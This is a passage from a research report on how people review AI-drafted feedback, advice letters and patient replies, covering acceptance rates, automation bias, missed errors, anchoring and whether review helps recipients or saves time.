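The drafts that teachers edited averaged 48 words, compared with 42 for the ones they accepted. Editing cut the edited drafts to 41 words on average. Teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter, which suggests comments on essays, also trimmed wordy suggestions. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), one assistant explained that busy students tend to skip long comments.

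Borchers and colleagues also sorted the comments by type, counting identical messages once. Corrective feedback indicates whether the student's answer is right, or gives the correct answer, with little explanation. High-information feedback adds an explanation or a strategy.

| Type of feedback | Accepted drafts | Edited drafts, before editing | Edited drafts, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-information | 41.9% | 59.9% | 48.0% |
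| Corrective | 58.1% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Praise or criticism only | under 1% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

Teachers were more likely to edit drafts that explained more, and their edits removed some of the explanation. The change was modest. Among 177 distinct edited drafts, the number with high-information feedback fell from 106 to 85, while the number with corrective feedback rose only from 71 to 77. Most of the rest became bare praise or criticism. Whether shorter comments are better depends on the student, because a struggling student may need the explanation that was cut.

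Some edits did much more than shorten the draft. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct statement with a comment that the answer was "very generic and incomplete". Another kept the praise but dropped the explanation and added a warning about suspected plagiarism, which the draft had not mentioned. A third replaced an English comment with one in Portuguese. Each of these counts as one of the 299 edited drafts, as does a draft from which a teacher only deleted "Keep it up!"

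Borchers and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly condensed the drafts rather than correcting them. Their evidence is a score for similarity of meaning, on which identical texts score 1. The drafts that teachers edited scored 0.88 on average against the final comments. But such scores are often insensitive to small words that matter. "You can drop statistics until Friday" and "You cannot drop statistics until Friday" would probably score as very similar, although they give opposite advice.

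### Can software predict which drafts people will edit?

Borchers and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it, and tested them on teachers whose data they had not used in training. The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.746, so it would rank an edited draft above an accepted one about 75% of the time. Software could use such predictions to put the drafts most likely to be edited at the top of the queue.

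The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.539 to 0.768, so the model might do little better than guessing for a new group of teachers. Its only input was the draft, without the student's answer or any information about the teacher's habits, which evidently matter a great deal.

Even a better model would predict which drafts teachers will edit rather than which drafts contain errors. If teachers mostly edit long drafts, the model will learn to flag long drafts, and a short comment with a factual error will go to the bottom of the queue.

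### Letters that advisers called ready to send

In the Money Advice Trust pilots, debt advisers rated just under half of the letters about their own calls as fit to send unchanged. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, calls these letters "ready to send", but the ratings record advisers' opinions and don't show what clients received.

The advisers also answered four questions about each letter, which makes it possible to compare their overall rating with the faults they found.

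| Fault the adviser reported | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misreports the advice | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something is missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| The wording may be wrong or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Advisers rated 48.1% of letters fit to send as they were, but even in the better pilot only 46.2% were free of all four faults, so advisers must have passed at least a few letters in which they had reported a fault. Some of these faults may have been trivial, such as a clumsy sentence. Money Advice Trust's figures also show that in the second pilot the model added fewer things that didn't belong, but left something out just as often.

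These advisers were far less willing than the Tutoria teachers to approve a text unchanged. A letter confirming debt advice is longer than a comment on a quiz answer and leaves more room for mistakes. The charity had also asked its advisers to look for specific faults, which people approving drafts during normal work may not do.

### Patient messages

Hospitals have the most data on drafted messages, partly because many use record software from the same company, Epic. The software shows the clinician the patient's message and a draft reply, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page.

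Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford Health Care for five weeks in the summer of 2023. GPT-4 wrote the drafts. The clinicians used a mean of 20% of them, where "used" means that they clicked "start with draft". The same clicks can produce three quite different rates:

- **20%** is the average of the clinicians' individual rates.
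- **14%** is the share of replies with a draft available in which someone used it (about 1,390 of 9,621).
- **11%** is the share of all replies that began from a draft (about 1,390 of 12,844).

The average of individual rates is the highest because it gives a doctor who answered five messages as much weight as a nurse who answered several hundred. Usage also varied by job. Clinical pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and primary care nurses used 11%, but there were only eight pharmacists and four primary care nurses.

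A longer deployment in New York had a similar rate. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity of 75 staff from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff started with the draft in 19.4% of cases where the software showed one, according to NYU Stern, New York University's business school. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its prompts, so some of the earlier reluctance was probably a reasonable response to poor drafts.

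The New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If the 19.4% covers only messages that received an answer, 4% of all drafts became the start of a reply. Counting the other 96% as rejected would be misleading, because many of the unanswered messages, such as a patient's "thank you", may have needed no reply.

At a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, the rate looks much higher. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians in the spring of 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%), but in 302 of these, the reply they sent had less than a 10% word match with the draft. The researchers suggest that some clinicians clicked the wrong button and then deleted the text. The other 227 replies, a quarter of the total, had a word match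 of at least 10%.

An example from Groningen shows how much a clinician can change a draft. A patient with norovirus was due to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed. The clinician's reply began with sympathy, recommended four weeks instead, and explained what would happen if the result was high. This draft would still count as used in a log that records only whether the clinician clicked to use it.

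Use of the drafts varied even more among Groningen's specialties than among Stanford's professions. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%. The drafts for all specialties came from the same general prompts, which may have suited some specialties' messages better than others.

The Stanford and Groningen hospitals both used GPT-4, and all three deployments had ended by September 2024. Clinicians may well use more of what current models write.

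### Used, accepted and approved

"Used", "accepted" and "approved" describe different events, and the studies divide them by different totals.

| Record | What counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoria | Teacher sends the draft unchanged | Drafts that teachers generated | 77.8% |
| Money Advice Trust | Adviser rates the letter fit to send | Letters that advisers rated | 48.1% |
| Stanford | Clinician starts from the draft | Replies with a draft available, averaged by clinician | 20% |
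| New York | Staff member starts from the draft | Cases where the software showed a draft | 19.4% |
| Groningen | Clinician starts from the draft | Replies in the study | 58% |
| Groningen | Reply has at least a 10% word match with the draft | Replies in the study | 25% |

A clinician who starts from a draft and rewrites every sentence has used the draft but not accepted it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots adopted few drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The acceptance rate at Stanford was therefore probably well below 20%. Approval differs from both use and acceptance because the approver may not be the sender. The 80% figure for Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, counts approvals by supervisors, who were not the senders.

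Having access to AI drafts is also different from using them. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 983,154 replies at Columbia University's medical centre. Replies took longer overall after the hospital introduced drafts, but those in which clinicians used a draft were quicker. A report that "clinicians with AI drafts" were faster or slower could therefore refer to everyone who had access to drafts or only to those who used them.

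The Tutoria teachers had asked for each draft and told the model what to conclude, whereas the hospital software produced drafts whether or not anyone wanted them. A doctor who ignores a draft has not checked it, so the table is not evidence that teachers are careless and doctors careful.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 drafts, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewer A reads them carefully and edits 22, including 9 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B edits 22 at random, which on average would include about 2 of the wrong ones. Assume that editing a wrong draft always removes the error.

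| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 22 | 22 |
| Acceptance rate | 78% | 78% |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 9 | about 2 |
| Wrong drafts sent | 1 | about 8 |
| Catch rate | 90% | about 22% |

Recipients get about eight times as many wrong messages from reviewer B as from the other reviewer, but a manager who looks only at the acceptance rate will think the two are equally good. The Tutoria teachers accepted almost exactly this share of drafts, but the study did not measure how many of the 1,349 drafts were wrong, so it is unclear which reviewer they resemble.

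A reviewer who shortened the 22 longest drafts might do no better than B. Long drafts can contain more errors, but cutting a sentence helps only if that sentence contains an error.

An acceptance rate can sometimes prove that review has failed, because a reviewer who accepts more drafts than are correct must have accepted some wrong ones. In the Money Advice Trust's second pilot, 81.1% of letters reported the advice correctly. An adviser who sent 90% of such letters unchanged would be misreporting the advice in at least 9 of every 100 letters drafted. This test requires a known error rate, and a lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that review worked. Reviewer B accepts 78 drafts when 90 are correct, but still sends about 8 wrong ones.

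### What else a log can show

Reading time can show that an adviser approved a draft without reading all of it. Lena's faulty draft has about 75 words, which take nearly 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so an adviser who approves it three seconds after first opening it cannot have read it all. A long reading time is much weaker evidence that the adviser did read it, since they may have been on the phone with the draft open.

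In hospital logs from Groningen, clinicians spent a median of 34 seconds on the screen before starting a blank reply and 53 seconds before starting from a draft they went on to use. The extra 19 seconds is enough to read a draft of about 50 words. But clinicians who later discarded nearly all of the draft had spent 54 seconds, so the time spent reading did not predict which drafts they would keep.

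*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) also found that doctors at the University of California San Diego spent longer reading once they had drafts. At Stanford, reading time did not change significantly overall. It rose by about 50 seconds among the clinical pharmacists and fell by about 50 seconds among the gastroenterology nurses, although both groups used drafts more than most of their colleagues. There were only eight pharmacists and ten nurses, so either change could be due to chance.

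The time measurements are crude. The Stanford study started timing when a clinician last opened the message, so someone who read it in the morning, then reopened and answered it in the afternoon, would appear to have answered quickly. The Groningen study excluded reading times above ten minutes because these probably reflected interruptions.

Logs can also show how much each reviewer edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that software drafted from recordings of clinic visits. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains part of this range, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors did. If a university assigned similar drafts to advisers at random, each adviser would receive about the same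 share of wrong ones, so it would be worth asking why one adviser edited 2% while colleagues edited 30%. The colleagues might be making unnecessary edits.

The subject of each edit matters too. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Poursoltan and colleagues, which found that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each to edit, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because there were so many of them. In a student advising office, a simple count of edits could likewise consist mostly of changed appointment times.

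No one can tell from these records whether an accepted draft was right. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the accepted drafts without knowing who approved them. A second adviser who checked 50 accepted drafts from each reviewer in the example would expect to find about 5 wrong ones from Reviewer B and at most 1 from Reviewer A.

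## Do reviewers catch wrong drafts, and do drafts change their own view?

Usage logs record what reviewers changed, but not what they should have changed. Some researchers therefore put errors in drafts on purpose, called seeded errors, so that they know which drafts need correcting. In the experiments so far, reviewers have missed most of the seeded errors. People also tend to do worse with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion.

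### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

The closest test of drafted messages is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, it involved 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each physician read 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

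- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms were urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

For each of these drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The average physician missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

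Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unedited, and 65% to 75% left the error in. At least a fifth of the physicians must therefore have edited each wrong draft without fixing the error, and a log would count those drafts as edited.

After reading a set of drafts in which more than one in five was wrong, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

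All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell from the study how many would have recognised the child's condition without one. Some may have missed it because of a gap in their own knowledge rather than because of the draft. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison group that sees no drafts.

### A wrong suggestion compared with none

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance, a programme with complicated rules. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that between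 53% and 100% of those each caseworker saw were correct.

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these questions correctly:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
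| **All 35** | **38%** | **72.9%** | **18.5%** |

The easy questions are the most informative. Three-quarters of the control group's answers to them were right, so most caseworkers evidently knew these rules. When caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, fewer than a third of their answers were right. The researchers assigned caseworkers to the groups at random, so the suggestion is the most likely cause of the drop. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions.

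The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

The suggestions still did more good than harm. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, averaged 57.1% on the whole test, compared with 49% for the control group. Those with the best chatbots averaged 76.3%. An organisation that measured only this average would see an improvement, even though its staff were giving wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly without the chatbot.

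The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. Advisers at work can check the rule book and might catch more errors that way, but only if they first suspect that something is wrong.

Wrong advice affected physicians in Pakistan even though they were free to consult other resources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

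The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

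### Does experience protect a reviewer?

In some studies, experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but never completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

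Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Right suggestions presumably improved accuracy, so these drops reflect both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice.

The advantage was smaller among tutors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. The caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

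Familiarity with technology may even make reviewers less likely to challenge AI errors. PsyPost describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers graded student work beside a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who described themselves as confident with technology. Schools and universities often choose such people to introduce new software to their colleagues.

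Trust has a similar effect on people who use chatbots to find information. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that participants with more trust in chatbots gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. This trust affects how much people accept but doesn't help them choose which answers to accept.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because the share of wrong drafts did not vary. Gosciak and colleagues did vary how often a chatbot was wrong. Caseworkers whose chatbot was wrong on almost half of the questions agreed with it about as often as those whose chatbot was always right. People can therefore follow wrong advice without first learning that the source is reliable.

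Advisers may still become complacent in ordinary work. The caseworkers' test took about half an hour, whereas an adviser may have read sound drafts every day for six months. Errors may also be much rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. There were errors in 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. Reviewers who see one wrong draft in a hundred could well catch a smaller share of the wrong drafts.

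Another proposed cause is fluent writing, since a confident paragraph can make a weak claim sound certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. Fluent text is not necessary for the effect, because the radiologists saw only a suggested category. In an older study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

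But written reasons may add to the problem. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors resisted wrong labels better than the public did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasoning as text. A written argument may give even knowledgeable readers a reason to doubt their own answers, or the study may have been too small to detect any remaining advantage for the tutors.

Reviewers follow wrong suggestions even when they have enough time. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each. The caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without, so those who followed wrong suggestions were not, on the whole, using them to finish sooner. Time pressure is still the most familiar explanation, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* summarises earlier research as showing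 that heavy workloads, complex tasks and limited time all make automation bias more likely.

Inattention probably plays some part. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a check that they were reading the instructions closely, although the results were similar without them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians, in which cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the physicians could notice some of the errors.

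### Are omissions harder to see?

There is good reason to expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than false statements, because they can check a statement against the record, but nothing on the page shows that one is missing. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) points out that the only complete check for missing information is to read the patient's whole record, which is the work the software was meant to save. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) notes that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question and think of a checklist that nobody has mentioned.

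The evidence from human reviewers doesn't show the expected difference between how often they catch omissions and how often they catch objective errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro's study caught roughly a quarter to a third of each. Five of the 20 physicians noticed the missing warning about the child's diabetes, and at most seven caught any one of the other errors. With only four wrong drafts, the study could easily miss a real difference.

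Reviewers catch more omissions when they are looking for them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared summaries with the source text and highlighted important sentences that were missing. Fox and colleagues report that these clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, and call the figure an optimistic upper bound. The three clinicians also co-authored the study, so they knew its purpose.

Software that checks drafts can miss omissions, a weakness that human reviewers were expected to have. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, then asked a language model to score both notes against a transcript of the consultation. They tried eight set-ups, which varied what the model had to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Counting ties as half, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of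 pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. But the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. A university that uses a language model to screen drafts before advisers read them should not assume that the screen will catch omissions. If Lena's draft leaves out the effect on her financial aid, her adviser may be the only one to notice.

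Omissions matter partly because they are common. In three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors. If reviewers catch omissions and false statements at the same rate, most of the errors they miss will be omissions.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also spoil a sound draft, for example by replacing the right deadline with one they remember from last year. Whether review reduces the number of wrong messages depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *h* the share of sound drafts that reviewers make wrong. If every error that a reviewer catches leads to a correct message, then:

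errors sent = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first term is the wrong drafts that reviewers miss, and the second is the sound drafts that they spoil. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of wrong drafts and spoil 2% of sound ones. These values are illustrative. The first is close to the result of Biro's study, and the second is a guess. For every 1,000 drafts:

| Wrong drafts before review | Missed by reviewers | Sound drafts spoiled | Wrong messages sent |
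|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 16 | 156 |
| 100 | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 20 | 14 | about 20 | about 34 |

When 10% of drafts are wrong, review lowers the error rate to 8.8%. When 2% are wrong, review raises it to 3.4%, so recipients would get fewer wrong messages if nobody edited the drafts. Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the ones it adds:

e = h ÷ (c + h) = 0.02 ÷ 0.32 = 6.25%

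As models improve, *e* falls towards zero and the share of wrong messages sent approaches *h*, so the reviewers' own slips become the main source of error. The catch rate may also fall if people check less carefully when drafts are nearly always right. With a catch rate of 15%, the error rate in drafts would have to be about 12% for review to remove as many errors as it adds.

Catching each error also takes more work as errors become rarer. If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those, they have to read about 167 drafts to correct one, and they spoil about three others in the process.

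How close real drafts are to the break-even point depends on the task and on who counts the errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in about 7% of 2,389 pieces of exam feedback written by GPT-4, even though the model had the instructors' correct solutions. With the illustrative values, review would leave that rate almost unchanged, at 6.8%. Current models would probably make fewer such errors on short feedback. Longer texts have more room for mistakes, and in 2026 Fox and colleagues reported at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes written by three commercial note-taking products. They also cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

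The rate at which reviewers spoil sound drafts is the least well measured of the three quantities. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly, and changed others by giving the language model instructions. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors, while direct editing was more precise. An adviser who tells the model to "make this shorter" should read the whole draft again, since the new version may have lost a condition or a date.

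People also reject good suggestions. The caseworkers got 27% of the 35 questions wrong when the suggestion beside them was correct. That is far above 2%, but they had to choose answers to difficult questions, and people who edit a finished message probably spoil fewer good drafts. Physicians can leave good advice unused too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model scored higher when it worked alone.

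The formula weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If the reviewer's slips are wrong room numbers and the errors caught include a child's undiagnosed diabetes, review is worthwhile even when far fewer than 6.25% of drafts are wrong. A university can also gain more from reducing *h*, the share of sound drafts that advisers spoil, than from asking advisers to read more carefully. If *h* were 0.5% instead of 2%, a catch rate of only 30% would reduce errors whenever more than 1.6% of drafts were wrong. Advisers could lower *h* by changing a fact or a recommendation only after checking it.

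### Anchoring: when the draft comes first

A draft can influence an adviser even if it contains no errors. Suppose Lena's adviser, without a draft, would suggest that she drop statistics and retake it in the summer. The draft instead recommends the quiz review session. The adviser confirms the time and room and sends the message without considering whether Lena should stay in the course. This is anchoring, in which the first suggestion a person sees influences their judgement. Seeding drafts with errors wouldn't detect it here, because both recommendations are defensible. Researchers have to compare advisers who see the suggestion before deciding with advisers who see it afterwards.

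Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, made this comparison at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked 33 first- and second-year students who had not yet chosen a major about their favourite and least favourite courses, interests and career plans. GPT-4 received the answers and a list of 111 majors, then recommended one major for each student and gave reasons. Then 25 academic advisers did the same, each for one or two students. The adviser chose a major before seeing GPT-4's recommendation for 17 students and after seeing it for the other 16.

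Advisers who saw GPT-4's answer first chose the same major 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those who chose before seeing it. Anchoring would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the order had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance in about 31% of such studies (p = 0.31).

The percentages come from very few cases. Advisers matched GPT-4 for six of 16 students in one group and five of 17 in the other. With one fewer match in the first group, the rates would have been 31% and 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −24 to +40 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a strong shift towards GPT-4's answer, no shift, or a considerable shift away from it. Reliably detecting a true rise from 29% to 38% would take more than 400 students in each group.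 A study of this size could reliably detect only a rise to somewhere above 70%.

Lekan and Pardos also generated recommendations that the advisers never saw, which gives an idea of how much agreement varies by chance:

| Source of the recommendation | Adviser chose first | Adviser saw GPT-4's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, shown to advisers | 29% | 38% |
| GPT-4 with the student's gender, ethnicity and parents' occupation, not shown | 41% | 25% |
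| GPT-3.5, not shown | 35% | 19% |

The groups differ by 16 points in the two lower rows, and anchoring to those answers can't explain the gap because no adviser read them. Chance and the mix of students in each group can evidently produce a larger gap than the 9 points in the top row. The table still provides weak evidence of anchoring. The unseen recommendations matched advisers' choices less often in the second group, so its students may have been harder to agree on, yet GPT-4's visible answers matched more often there. This too depends on a few students.

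Counting only exact matches could miss cases where GPT-4's answer partly influenced the adviser. For three students in the group where advisers saw GPT-4's answer first, GPT-4 recommended computer science and the adviser chose a combination of electrical engineering, computer science and business. These count as disagreements, but the advisers may have started from GPT-4's answer and refined it, or reached their own answers independently.

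A draft's influence can sometimes benefit the student. One adviser wrote that bioengineering was a good recommendation that had "totally slipped my mind", because they worked with students from another school. On average, advisers rated GPT-4's recommendations and reasons 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, although they chose the same major only a third of the time. They could apparently find a recommendation reasonable without preferring it to their own. An adviser who approves a draft because it is reasonable may therefore send advice they would not have given unprompted.

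Larger experiments leave little doubt that a suggestion can change a professional's answer. On easy questions, for example, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave far fewer right answers than similar caseworkers who saw none. The caseworker experiment does not show whether they came to believe the suggestion or merely deferred to it. The client gets the wrong answer either way, but a reminder to check is more likely to help someone who deferred without thinking than someone who checked and was persuaded.

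The effect may come mainly from seeing a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true, with several kinds of help from an AI system, in cases where the system was unsure. Seeing the system's verdict made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve overall. Seeing only the evidence the system had found, alongside search results, helped when the hidden verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. The equivalent for Lena's adviser would be to see the missed quizzes, the earlier grades and the financial aid rule before reading any recommendation.

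## Does reviewed advice help the people who receive it, and does it save time?

Reviewers who miss errors can still send better advice than they would have written alone, if most of the drafts are good. Two randomised trials at American universities tested this with teaching assistants. When the assistants had a language model's suggestions, students in one trial revised their essays better, and students in the other got more feedback. The assistants saved no time in either trial.

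### Better essays, same test scores

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports the main trial of FeedbackWriter, the tool that suggests comments on student essays. The trial involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. Each student wrote two essays and revised each one after receiving comments on a first draft. The assistants commented on 1,366 drafts and revisions, 703 of them with suggestions from the tool.

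The tool uses a rubric of about 35 points that an essay should cover, for example that buyers and sellers both bear the burden of a tax. For each point, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay makes the point and drafts a comment. If the point is missing, the comment gives a hint but not the answer. The comment box stays empty until the assistant inserts the model's comment or a stock comment from earlier semesters, or writes a new one.

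The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, each with a section of students, to work with or without suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without suggestions had the same rubric and stock comments. Because of the swap, a strict assistant or a strong section cannot explain the result. But the researchers randomised only 11 sections, so chance could affect the result more than if they had randomised the 354 students individually.

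| Average | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
| Revision | 69% | 67% |
| Gain from first draft to revision | 23 points | 17 points |
| Quiz after the revision | 59% | 56% |
| Length of comments per essay | 286 words | 157 words |

The suggestions raised the revision score by about 5 percentage points, or roughly two points on the rubric, after adjustment for the first draft and other differences. The effect size was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which would move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

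The quiz scores do not show a similar benefit. Scores were much lower on the second quiz than on the first, and the second quiz made up a larger share of the results in the group without suggestions, which alone would put that group's average about three points lower. The researchers' adjusted estimate was −0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Their adjustment also held the quality of the revision constant, so it leaves out anything students learned by revising better, but their figures imply that this was worth less than half a point. Students can evidently improve a paragraph in response to a hint without getting better at using the idea elsewhere. The researchers suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea.

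Caution is also needed with the essay scores because the same software assessed the essays for the assistants and scored the revisions. Students who followed its comments were therefore revising towards the interpretation of the rubric used to score them. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with the software on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements, which is reasonably good, but the remaining disagreements could still have favoured one group. The quiz avoids this problem because people marked it by hand without knowing which group a student was in.

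### What the assistants kept and reversed

On the 703 essays with suggestions, the assistants gave 6,121 comments. Of these, 51.3% came from the language model's suggestions and about 22% from the stock comments. The assistants edited 806 of the comments they had inserted, or 18%. They also reversed 11.3% of the model's judgements about whether an essay had made a point, an average of 2.83 per essay.

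These assistants clearly chose among the suggestions. In interviews, they said they made their own judgement before checking the model's suggestion. But the number of reversals doesn't show how many errors they caught.

The expert disagreed with the software on 15.4% of judgements, and the assistants reversed 11.3%. If the software was wrong on 15.4% of judgements in the assistants' essays too, and every reversal was correct, the assistants caught 73% of its wrong judgements (11.3 ÷ 15.4). That is an upper limit, because they caught fewer if some reversals were mistakes. It is also rough, because the two percentages come from different sets of essays and the expert can be wrong too.

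Reversals fell from 4.74 per first draft on the first assignment to 0.67 on the second. The researchers credit a clearer rubric. For example, where the rubric had asked students to discuss the policies covered in class, the instructors changed it to ask for at least two from a named set. Growing trust in the tool probably doesn't explain the drop, because the groups swapped between assignments, so the assistants who used suggestions on the second had worked without them on the first. Rewriting a vague rubric may therefore prevent errors that reviewers would otherwise have to catch one at a time.

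Students' revisions scored about half a percentage point higher for each additional critical comment that an assistant took from the model. This is only a correlation, since the assistants decided which essays needed such comments. Students in the group with suggestions also received nearly twice as many words, so the trial can't separate the effect of better comments from the effect of more comments.

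### Feedback that nobody had to write

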